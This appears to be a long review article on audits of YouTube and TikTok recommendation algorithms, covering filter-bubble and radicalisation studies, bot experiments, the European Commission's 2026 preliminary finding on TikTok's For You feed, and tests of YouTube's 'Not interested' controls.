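Browsing records of this kind can't show which recommendations people ignored. If someone clicks on the only far-right video on a homepage, the record looks the same as if the homepage had offered nothing else. The viewer's preference would explain most of the choice in the first case and none of it in the second.

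### Who follows recommendations to extremist channels?

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) partly solved this problem in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* by using a browser extension to save the recommendations beside each video. They followed 1,181 Americans from July 21 to December 31, 2020. They classed white supremacist channels, among others, as "extremist", and used "alternative" for channels that they say try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised.

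About 20 participants (1.7%) accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and about 7 (0.6%) accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of the views of alternative channels, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of extremist channels.

Hostility towards women, measured in an earlier survey in 2018, strongly predicted this viewing. In the researchers' statistical model, expected time on alternative channels rose from 0.4 minutes a week at the lowest level of hostility to 383 minutes at the highest.

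Chen and colleagues also counted how often someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel when they weren't already subscribed to any channel of that type. It happened in about one in 10,000 video visits and to 3% of participants. This is a low estimate of the recommender's influence, because it leaves out anyone who had subscribed after an earlier recommendation.

The saved recommendations make it possible to compare what YouTube offered with what people chose. The table shows the share that led to alternative or extremist channels.

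| Video being watched | Recommendations shown | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative channel | 50% | 54% |
| Extremist channel | 54% | 74% |

People watching alternative channels followed recommendations for such channels only slightly more often than if they had clicked at random. People watching extremist channels clearly preferred recommendations for extremist channels. But YouTube recommended both types very rarely compared with mainstream and other videos, so much of the difference in viewing was already present in what it offered. The recommender wasn't solely responsible, though, because it based its recommendations partly on these people's subscriptions and viewing.

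Chen and colleagues make no causal claim. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, and they note that earlier recommendations could have led some participants to these channels and even increased their resentment before the 2018 survey. Records of what YouTube recommended and what people watched don't show what the same people would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else.

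### Bots that stop copying the viewer

To separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's, Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran counterfactual bots in early 2023. They used the histories of 125 viewers, of which 32 were centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right viewing. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then kept copying the viewer, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one always took "up next", one picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

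For centrist histories, all four bots watched videos with similar political scores. For far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that kept copying the viewer, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In the researchers' regression, replacing ten centrist videos in the first 60 with far-right ones widened the gap between the copying bot and the "up next" bot by about 0.04, or half the standard deviation of the political scores. Results were similar for far-left histories. The pattern also held when the bots subscribed to the three channels that the heaviest far-right viewers visited most.

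The researchers classified each history using only its first 60 videos. Using all 120 could have selected people whose viewing became more partisan in the second half, which would have exaggerated the gap.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used the bots to explain a pattern from the 2016–2019 panel. People who watched four far-right videos in one session later increased their far-right viewing by about 30 seconds a day more than similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. But when bots copied such a burst and then followed recommendations, their viewing was less partisan than the real viewers'. The researchers therefore think that the burst signals a change in the viewer's interests, rather than causing YouTube to recommend much more of the same.

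They conclude that recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch, which is true relative to what these viewers actually watched. In the invented example, the equivalent comparison is between the random viewer's 40% and the partisan viewer's 86%. But 40% is still eight times the share a fresh account would get, so recommendations can be milder than the viewer's choices and still form a filter bubble. A more moderate average score also doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of videos.

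The experiment had no fresh account for comparison, but the forgetting-time experiment is a partial substitute. Bots that kept copying far-right viewers got more partisan homepages than bots that had switched to a moderate viewer's history. Haroon and colleagues also found that recommendations leaned towards the politics of the videos their bots had watched. A far-right history therefore makes recommendations more partisan, even if they remain less partisan than the viewer's own choices.

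The recommender also influenced the viewer's path, because these people had used YouTube normally and could click on its recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues still treat the whole gap between the two kinds of bot as the viewer's preference. In the example, they would attribute 46 points to preference, although the partisan viewer would watch far-right videos only 32% of the time if given a fresh account's recommendations. Some viewers may also have discovered a favourite channel through a recommendation long before the recorded history began.

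Timing may have widened the gap too. The viewers' histories included the campaign period for the 2022 American midterm elections, while the bots got their recommendations in early 2023, when YouTube may have had less new political content to recommend.

### Changing the recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and controlled what it recommended. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. The first began in June 2021 and used videos about gun control, while the second and third began in April 2022 and used videos about the minimum wage.

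In these three experiments, each person started with one video and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four. The balanced version of the site offered two videos from each side of the issue. The slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and the researchers randomly chose a side for moderates.

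Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12. With both kinds of recommendations, liberals and conservatives watched 4 to 5 points more from their own side than they would have by choosing at random. On this site, the recommendations therefore had a larger effect than people's preference for their own side.

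Preferences probably matter more on YouTube than on the purpose-built site, where every video was about the same issue and nobody could switch from gun control to football. People there also had trouble acting on their preferences, because they could judge a video's political side from its thumbnail better than chance but far from perfectly. YouTube viewers can also leave a list of recommendations they don't like. In a test on another purpose-built site, *WatchLens* (2026), people returned to the homepage more often when the recommendations beside the video were more diverse.

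The slanted version had little effect on beliefs. Liu and colleagues combined survey answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and had enough participants to reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant shifts in policy opinions, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The third experiment had the largest sample, so the others may have missed similar effects. But the second experiment covered the same issue and found no such shift, so both shifts could also be due to chance.

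The slanted version would only slightly change the viewing of someone who picks at random, which helps explain the small effects. It responded only to the last video, so a single choice from the other side reversed the slant. For a random picker, the chance of a video from the starting side is 75% for the first choice, 63% for the second, 56% for the third and 53% for the fourth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version, which amounts to about half a video more from the starting side over four choices. The actual effect on liberals was about a quarter of a video. We wouldn't expect so small a difference to change many minds, even if the videos were persuasive.

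The videos seemed to persuade some people. Among moderates who used the slanted version, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment, which began in May 2024, tested a rabbit hole more directly. The researchers gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became more extreme and others stayed at the same level, but which kind people watched made no detectable difference to their opinions.

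Sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with months of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also based the site's recommendations on links between videos rather than on anyone's watch history, so the experiments didn't test the kind of personalisation that could keep a real viewer in a bubble. A viewer's range of videos can also narrow without their opinions changing.

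Liu and colleagues also mention a longer experiment, by Haroon and others, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led them to watch more balanced news but didn't detectably change their attitudes.

### Experiments on live platforms

A platform can measure the effect of personalisation by switching it off for randomly chosen users. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, ran this experiment with an Indian platform that resembles TikTok but has text and image posts as well as videos. From February to December 2023, about 2 million users got randomised feeds, while 6 million kept their personalised ones. The software gave each person in the first group a randomly generated set of tastes close to the average user's, so the baseline was more like an average feed than a random sample of everything on the platform.

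Kalra used software that detects abusive language to count the "toxic" posts seen by active users who read Hindi. The main concern was abuse of India's Muslim minority. The table shows the average number of toxic posts seen in a month by the users who had seen the most and the fewest before the experiment.

| Earlier exposure to toxic posts | Personalised feed | Random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 38 | About 19 |
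| Lowest | 10 | 13 |

The gap between these groups was 28 toxic posts with personalised feeds but only about 6 with random ones. It shrank partly because the group with the highest earlier exposure viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind once their feeds became random. If they had viewed as many as before, they would have seen about 25 toxic posts, and the gap would still have shrunk by more than half. The recommender was therefore responsible for much of the difference in what people saw, although it had learned that difference from their earlier behaviour.

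People's own tastes had more influence on what they shared. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts on average, but were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups afterwards. Many users evidently valued the personalised feed, since the random one cut the time people spent on the platform by 35%.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Netflix, which compared an unchanged recommender with one that engineers kept improving. It ran from February to April 2025 and included about 8.6 million subscribers. The improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. All the researchers worked for Netflix. Like the count of recommended videos for YouTube's PLUM, this result describes the audience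 as a whole, not the range of titles each person watched. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment can't show what personalisation itself does.

Recommendations can also affect the preferences a viewer appears to have. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made randomly chosen users more likely to see videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and people continued to use the platform more for several weeks afterwards.

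Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had previously shown some of these viewers too few celebrity videos to learn that the viewers liked them. It learned this from their reactions to the campaign and went on suggesting related videos. The campaign might also have created some of the interest. In either case, researchers who had copied one of these viewers' histories into a bot before the campaign would have mistaken the lack of celebrity videos for the viewer's own preference.

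## Why do careful studies of the same platform disagree?

Two teams can use the same baseline on the same platform and still get different results. They may train their bots differently, collect their data in different years, or sort and measure videos by different rules.

### How researchers set up their bots

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) changed one feature of their YouTube bots at a time to see how each change affected the recommendations. They don't say when the bots ran, but the recommendations included videos about scandals involving Will Smith, Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, which suggests 2022.

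Each bot watched 32 training videos and a seed video, then followed recommendations for ten steps. One training set came from fringe Reddit forums, such as a flat-earth forum, and its videos averaged 25,000 views. The other set covered the same topics with popular videos, averaging 5.9 million views. The team measured the recommended videos' popularity, their spread across channels, and their subjects, based on titles and descriptions. It also ran identical bots at the same time to measure how much recommendations vary by chance.

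| What differed between the bots | Did the recommendations differ? |
|---|---|
| Fringe or popular training videos | Yes in popularity, and in subject if the seed was a fringe video |
| Fringe or popular seed | Yes in popularity and subject, and in channels if the training videos were fringe |
| History kept or cleared after training | Yes in popularity and subject |
| Recommendations after one step or ten | Yes on all three measures |
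| Logged in, or recognised only by cookies | No significant difference |
| Watching 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of each video | No significant difference |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | No significant difference |

The last three results don't rule out that these choices matter. The comparisons were small, and watching 10% of a long video may be enough for YouTube to count it as a view.

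The number of steps made the largest difference. After one step, the recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views and were as varied as if they came equally from about 24 channels. After ten steps, the figures were 6.0 million views and about nine channels. A researcher who stopped after one step would therefore report more popular and varied recommendations than one who continued. This is evidence that chains narrow, but the bots' history may not be the cause, because the experiment had no anonymous chains for comparison.

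Chandio and colleagues conclude that the seed matters much more than the training videos, but their averages suggest that the two matter about equally. Replacing popular training videos with fringe ones reduced the average views of recommended videos by 31% or 58%, depending on the seed. Replacing the popular seed with the fringe one reduced them by 27% or 65%, depending on the training videos. Even so, the seed was a single video and had about as much influence as the 32 training videos before it.

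The conclusion also depends on the comparison. Bots trained on fringe videos and started from a fringe seed video got recommendations averaging about 1.8 million views. The other bots' recommendations averaged far more, so YouTube seems to favour obscure videos for viewers of fringe videos. But the seed video had only 7,100 views, so YouTube also seems to lead these viewers from obscure videos to popular ones.

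Chance can produce large differences too. Two batches of bots with the same popular training videos and the same popular seed got recommendations averaging 7.2 million and 10.7 million views. The only significant effect of the seed on the range of channels may also be due to chance. With fringe training, channel entropy was 4.0 bits after the popular seed and 3.4 bits after the fringe seed, but another batch with the same fringe training and popular seed had an entropy of 3.5 bits.

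### YouTube before and after 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Outside evaluators rate videos, with up to nine opinions on each, and YouTube uses the ratings to train software that looks for similar content.

In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes to recommendations and a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos when recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the changes to every market where it operates. It also set a goal of keeping views of this kind below 0.5%.

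Outsiders can't check the 70% figure without YouTube's viewing data and its list of borderline videos. The figure also leaves out recommendations from channels that people subscribe to. In Chen and colleagues' 2020 panel, subscribers accounted for most views of alternative and extremist channels, so the changes may have had little effect on the people who watched the most.

YouTube said that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, a smaller share than meditation videos. A 70% fall in such a small category would hardly show up in a study of average viewing, but it could completely change the results of a study of fringe channels.

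Tufekci made her accusation about radicalisation in 2018. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations between May and July 2019, while YouTube was making these changes, and Papadamou and colleagues collected theirs that autumn. Both teams found few paths to extreme videos, but this can't show that Tufekci was wrong about the earlier system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel does go back to 2016, but its browsing records show what people watched, not what YouTube offered them.

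Nobody outside YouTube can now test the 2018 system, because a fair test would need the old software, the old catalogue and the viewing data the software learned from. Repeating the early audits on today's YouTube is also difficult. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* notes that YouTube has withdrawn the data-access functions that made many of those audits possible.

### An attempt to repeat audits of TikTok

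*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports an attempt in January and February 2025 to repeat two earlier audits. One was Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), whose data were by then more than three and a half years old. The other was a study by Vombatkere and colleagues, whose bots had run about two years earlier.

The work took about nine person-months. The published code for the first audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the second team's code didn't work. The papers also left out details such as how long bots should watch in some tests. Boeker and Urman had given some bots an interest in a sports event that was long over by the time of the new study, so the new team had to choose other interests.

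TikTok had changed as well. About one in four items was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream, and the website's code changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. It banned bots in Italy so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit there.

Several results were different in 2025. The feeds of two bots that behaved identically were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. Following a creator had been the strongest signal of interest, but in 2025 the strongest was watching. Watching more than 75% of a video had previously made little further difference, whereas in 2025 watching a video four times had a strong effect.

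However, TikTok may not have changed how much weight it gives to following. When the team requested the bots' records from TikTok, the records included nearly all the viewing but lacked the likes and follows for most accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website. TikTok may therefore have ignored these follows because it never recorded them. Kaplan and colleagues studied the mobile app, while most earlier audits had used the website.

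The choice of measure could reverse a result. In one test, bots watched 25 random videos out of every 250 for longer than the rest, while control bots treated all videos alike. The team expected a personalised feed to move towards less popular videos. Average popularity fell by 38% for the control bots and only 2% for the bots that watched some videos longer, which suggests that longer viewing made the feed less personalised. When the team compared hashtags instead, longer viewing appeared to be the strongest signal. The hashtag differences were only about one or two percentage points, so neither ranking is secure.

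How much location seemed to matter depended on how strictly the team compared hashtags. When they measured the share of hashtags in common, the feeds of American bots were 25–38% similar to each other, and most of the feeds from other countries were only about a tenth as similar. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared even one hashtag, the figures were 80–90% among American bots and about 65% between countries.

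Two similar figures for TikTok measure different things. In 2025, about 36% of videos matched the bots' interests, and the team considered this similar to Vombatkere and colleagues' earlier estimate that TikTok draws on users' interests for 30–50% of videos. The 2025 figure counts any video with hashtags such as "food", "comedy" or "love", which a bot with no interests would also see often.

### Definitions, labels and literature reviews

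Literature reviews disagree as sharply as the studies they cover. Bruns (2019) found little evidence that filter bubbles exist, but Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues confidently concluded in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023) that they do.

The second verdict rests on little direct evidence. Areeb and colleagues classified four studies as having tested for a filter bubble and found one, two as having tested and found none, and 27 as having assumed that filter bubbles exist. (In the text, they count three supporting experiments, not four.) The 27 were likely to outnumber the rest because Areeb and colleagues specifically looked for papers that proposed remedies. The four supporting studies covered online shopping, films and web television, not YouTube or TikTok.

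One of the two opposing studies found that people who followed music recommendations bought more music in common. This is evidence against an audience splitting into separate groups, but each person's range could still have shrunk. *What are Filter Bubbles Really?* defines a filter bubble in terms of the diversity of one user's recommendations over time, so the result would not count against a filter bubble under that definition.

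Bruns made a different comparison, between people who use search engines and social media and people who don't. He argued that the users generally see a more varied range of news. That may be true even of someone whose YouTube homepage is very narrow, because they can also find news through search, friends and other websites.

A larger review, *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern across 129 studies. It used "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, and counted 76 studies that supported the idea, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. Studies of who interacts with whom online tended to support it, while surveys of everything people read and watch tended not to. Both kinds of study can be right about the same person, who may share posts only from political allies but also watch the national television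 news.

Not all 76 studies count as evidence for filter bubbles on video platforms, because most of the research concerned Twitter or Facebook and very little covered short videos. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that journals may be more willing to publish positive results.

Albert and colleagues, in the most recent of these reviews, recommend grouping studies by whether they measure recommendations, behaviour or preferences before comparing their findings. They also point out that researchers usually blame the algorithm and seldom test the design of the page. This omission is serious for video because a homepage offers a choice and a short-video feed does not.

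The way researchers label videos can affect their results as much as their definitions do. Sukiennik and colleagues' records show narrowing across broad categories but not across finer ones. A video can also count as partisan when researchers score it by its channel, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did, but not when they score it by who shared it, as Haroon and colleagues did.

Averages can also hide the people who are most affected, such as the few members of Chen and colleagues' panel who did most of the viewing of alternative channels. Researchers can therefore reach different answers from the same data, depending on whether they ask about the typical viewer or whether anyone is at risk.

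### Does YouTube lean left or right?

Two large experiments contradict each other about YouTube's political lean. Haroon and colleagues ran centrist bots in early 2022 or earlier, and the bots got more right-leaning than left-leaning recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran new accounts between December 2022 and January 2023, and the accounts got far more left-wing than right-wing recommendations.

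Chandio and colleagues suggest that the conflict may come from differences in login status, viewing time and the choice of seed video. Their experiment found no significant effect of login status or viewing time. The choice of seed video can't explain the conflict either, because Haroon and colleagues recorded the homepage before their bots opened one.

Differences in labelling are a more likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues put "anti-woke" videos in a separate class, whereas Haroon and colleagues would probably have counted many of them as right-leaning. The accounts also had different watch histories, since Haroon and colleagues' bots had already watched 100 centrist political videos. YouTube might also have changed between the two experiments. Applying both sets of labels to the same recommendations would show how much of the disagreement comes from labelling. Until someone does this,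 we can't tell from either study which way YouTube leaned.

### Comparing like with like

The table lists the main studies by the date of their data. "History" means what an account had watched before researchers recorded its recommendations.

| Study and data | Surface | History | Baseline | Claim tested | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2016–2019 | All desktop viewing on YouTube | Real | Earlier in the session | More far-right videos as a session goes on | No, on average |
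| Huang and Yang, 2019 | YouTube "up next" | None | Other categories | Stays on topic | From 5% (travel) to 97% (cars) |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, May–July 2019 | YouTube sidebar and channel pages | None | Large media channels | Leads to the alt-right | Rarely through videos, more often through channels |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev, by December 2019 | YouTube sidebar | None | None | Leads to extreme channels | No, mostly to mainstream ones |
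| Chen and colleagues, July–December 2020 | YouTube sidebar | Real | None | Leads non-subscribers to more extreme channels | Rarely |
| Brown and colleagues, fall 2020 | YouTube sidebar | Real | Users with other politics | Matches the viewer's politics | Not under fixed rules |
| Srba and colleagues, March 2021 | YouTube homepage | 40 videos | Before training | Misinformation remains after 40 rebuttals | Clearly only for 9/11 |
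| Haroon and colleagues, by early 2022 | YouTube homepage and "up next" | 100 videos | Centrist bots | Congenial, and more extreme with each step | Congenial, but hardly more extreme |
| Le Merrer and colleagues, February–March 2022 | YouTube homepage | Up to 20 videos | Before training, and control bots | Follows the topic | Yes, from 6% to 58% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, December 2022–January 2023 | YouTube homepage | 30 videos | Old class against new | Political bubbles are hard to leave | Depends on the direction |
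| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, early 2023 | YouTube homepage and sidebar | Copied from real viewers | The viewer's own choices | More partisan than the viewer's choices | No, less partisan |
| Baumann and colleagues, June–August 2024 | TikTok feed | Built up during the test | Bots with another interest | Follows the topic | Yes, about eight times as common |
| Pecher and colleagues, September 2025 and January 2026 | TikTok feed | 25 or more videos | Cooking videos | Stays on a polarising topic | Yes for politics, hardly for climate change |

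Some of the conflicts disappear when we compare only studies that make the same claim about the same part of YouTube. Haroon and colleagues found that homepage recommendations matched an account's politics, while Brown and colleagues found no partisan difference in the recommendations shown beside assigned videos. Both findings can be true, especially since Chandio and colleagues found that a single seed video can strongly influence what YouTube recommends next.

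Studies of extremism also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Haroon and colleagues (2022) and Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) both found an average change from step to step close to zero, although the first team warned of increasingly radical videos and the second reported a moderating influence. Their main results differ because Haroon's team compared partisan bots with centrist ones, while Hosseinmardi's team compared recommendations with the viewers' own choices.

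Results can also vary by topic within a study that treats every topic the same way. Srba and colleagues found differences between conspiracy theories, and Pecher and colleagues found them between polarising topics. YouTube and TikTok evidently handle some topics differently from others, but outsiders can't tell whether this comes from company policy, the supply of videos or the habits of other viewers.

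TikTok's political lean is also unresolved. Two studies found opposite skews, one in 2024 and the other in January 2026, but they collected their data more than a year apart.

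## Do the platforms' safeguards against repetition work, and what do regulators demand?

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026), it objects to a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more someone interacts with it. The Commission says this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok has safeguards against this repetition, but the Commission considers them ineffective.

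### The case against TikTok

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and effectively reduce the risks their recommender systems create. The Commission alleges that TikTok did neither adequately. It says TikTok's measures to diversify the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended" (press release IP/26/2361, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). Pressing "not interested" may not be enough either, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something.

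The Commission uses "rabbit hole" loosely. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official who described a chain of hundreds or even thousands of videos of the same kind. The Commission's case is therefore about persistence and doesn't depend on the disputed evidence about radicalisation.

Most of the public evidence comes from the briefing for journalists that Martin describes. Officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Six to ten of Baumann and colleagues' TikTok bots together watched about that many videos in 2024. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms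 couldn't game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how large the effect was.

Independent experiments support the general claim that TikTok recommends more of what people watch. But the experiments mostly used topics such as gaming and cooking, and TikTok may treat videos about sadness or dieting differently.

TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. In the quoted reply, TikTok doesn't specify which parts of the findings it considers wrong.

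TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and respond in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that the procedure has no fixed deadline and that the Commission would rather have the problem fixed than impose a fine.

### How dispersion works

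*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that TikTok published under the DSA in 2025. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for similar videos that each comply with its rules but may affect the well-being of someone who watches many of them. The company acknowledges that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what people see. Its main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of such videos.

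Isola points out that TikTok doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. It writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Without knowing the limit, outsiders can't tell how much protection the models offer, because breaking up a run of videos need not reduce the total. Suppose the models allowed at most two sad videos in a row. The feed could then repeat this pattern indefinitely, where S is a sad video and O is anything else:

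S S O S S O S S O

Two thirds of these videos are sad. In a randomly ordered feed with that share, runs of sad videos would average three videos. This invented rule would shorten the average run to two and reduce the chance that a sad video is followed by another from 67% to 50%, but the viewer would still see just as many sad videos.

Dispersion also depends on how TikTok sorts videos into themes. If weight-loss recipes and gym transformations count as separate themes, a feed could alternate between them without TikTok counting them as a series of similar videos.

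YouTube has a comparable safeguard for teenagers. In November 2023, it announced limits, starting in the United States, on repeated recommendations of certain videos that may be harmless on their own. These videos include ones that compare people's physical features, idealise particular body weights or fitness levels, or show intimidation without physical contact.

To test these limits, researchers would need accounts with the same watch history but users of different ages. They could then compare how often the restricted themes appear and how often one such video follows another. Most of the YouTube experiments described so far predate the limits. ISD's newer accounts belonged to fictional men aged 29 or 30, so they couldn't show any effect on teenagers.

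### Removals and button presses don't measure repetition

In its 2025 assessment, TikTok placed Concentrated Content in a wider category called "Online Engagement Risks". It rated the severity of these risks as medium-high and their probability as likely. After accounting for its safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as medium.

Isola objects that TikTok based this lower rating partly on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. Suppose someone would see 200 videos in an evening, including 100 permitted videos about sadness and four that break the rules on self-harm. TikTok could remove all four and report complete success, but the viewer would still see the 100 videos about sadness.

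As Isola notes, TikTok's evidence for its user controls has a similar weakness, because it measures how many people use them rather than what happens afterwards. If a million people refreshed their feeds in a month, the count would be the same whether the old topic disappeared for good or returned the next day. The number of presses could even rise if a button worked badly, because people would have to keep pressing it.

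A better measure is a theme's share of several hundred consecutive recommendations. To find out what dispersion achieves, TikTok could compare this share in two randomly chosen groups:

effect of dispersion = average share without dispersion − average share with dispersion

Random assignment would give both groups about the same base rate, so the base rate would cancel out when the groups are compared. Self-transition probabilities would show whether dispersion breaks up runs of similar videos, but not whether it reduces the total number of those videos.

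An average can hide the few people most at risk, so TikTok would also need to report how many people in each group had feeds where, for example, more than half of the videos were on a single sensitive theme, and for how many days.

### A safeguard withheld from 15 million people

TikTok has run an experiment with much the same design but a different purpose. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's August 2026 report on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year.

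According to 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026), TikTok designed the withheld feature to keep people from watching too many videos of one category in a row, when the videos are harmless individually but riskier in large numbers. This closely matches TikTok's later description of dispersion.

TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people keep using the app. It could also have used the experiment to test whether the feature reduced repetition, by comparing how often sensitive themes appeared in the two groups' feeds. The press reports on the document mention no such result.

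The group without the feature included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break its rules, and almost 10% broke them. According to the review, quoted in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), TikTok's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design".

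If TikTok had removed every video that broke its rules, about 5,500 permitted videos on these themes would have remained. The review describes what one person saw. It can't show how different his feed would have been with the feature, and it doesn't establish why he died.

On August 19, 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent TikTok a letter with 13 questions and asked for answers by September 1. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for the complete document, the names of all employees who knew about the experiment, and the date executives learned of it. They also asked why TikTok had included minors. Their broadest request was for a list of every American experiment in which TikTok had withheld, disabled, delayed or reduced a safety feature, with the number of users and minors affected.

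Bloomberg Businessweek published the document in September, according to Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026). When Bloomberg asked about it, TikTok replied that it continues to invest in safety, including systems and teams that find and remove videos that break its rules. This reply doesn't address the main issue, since most of the videos in the review were within the rules.

The senators criticise TikTok for withholding a safeguard, while the Commission wants it to test its algorithm regularly. These demands can conflict, because a platform needs some kind of comparison group to know whether a safeguard works. TikTok could avoid much of this conflict by testing on bots, or by comparing a weaker version of the safeguard with a stronger one so that no user goes without it.

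### Which buttons work on YouTube?

Viewers can also try to change their recommendations themselves. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's controls in August 2022. Each bot logged in and watched up to 30 minutes of each of 40 videos from channels in one category: alt-right, political left, political right or antitheist (atheists who actively criticise religion). The chosen category never filled more than half of the homepage.

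Each bot then used one method repeatedly to try to remove the topic:

| Method | What the bot did each time |
|---|---|
| Not interested | Pressed this button on the first homepage video from the topic |
| Don't recommend channel | Pressed this button on the first homepage video from the topic |
| Dislike a recommendation | Opened the first homepage video from the topic and disliked it |
| Dislike a watched video | Opened a video from its history and disliked it |
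| Delete history | Deleted the most recent video from its history |
| Watch something else | Watched a video from a politically neutral news outlet |
| Nothing (control) | Refreshed the homepage |

"Not interested" worked best. It significantly reduced recommendations from all four categories, by 88% on average. A reduction of that size would shrink a topic from half of someone's homepage to 6%. The control bots make this result more convincing because they show how much the homepage would have changed without any attempt to remove the topic.

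No method significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the recommendations beside videos. Watching the 40 videos had also changed these recommendations much less than it had changed the homepage, so there was less to remove. These recommendations depend mainly on the video being played, so a viewer who clears a topic from the homepage may still see plenty of it after opening another video on the topic.

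The bots were also more persistent than most people would be, since they looked for the topic after every refresh and pressed the button whenever they found it. In a survey of 300 American adults by the same team, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is fewer than half of all participants. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5 and thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better.

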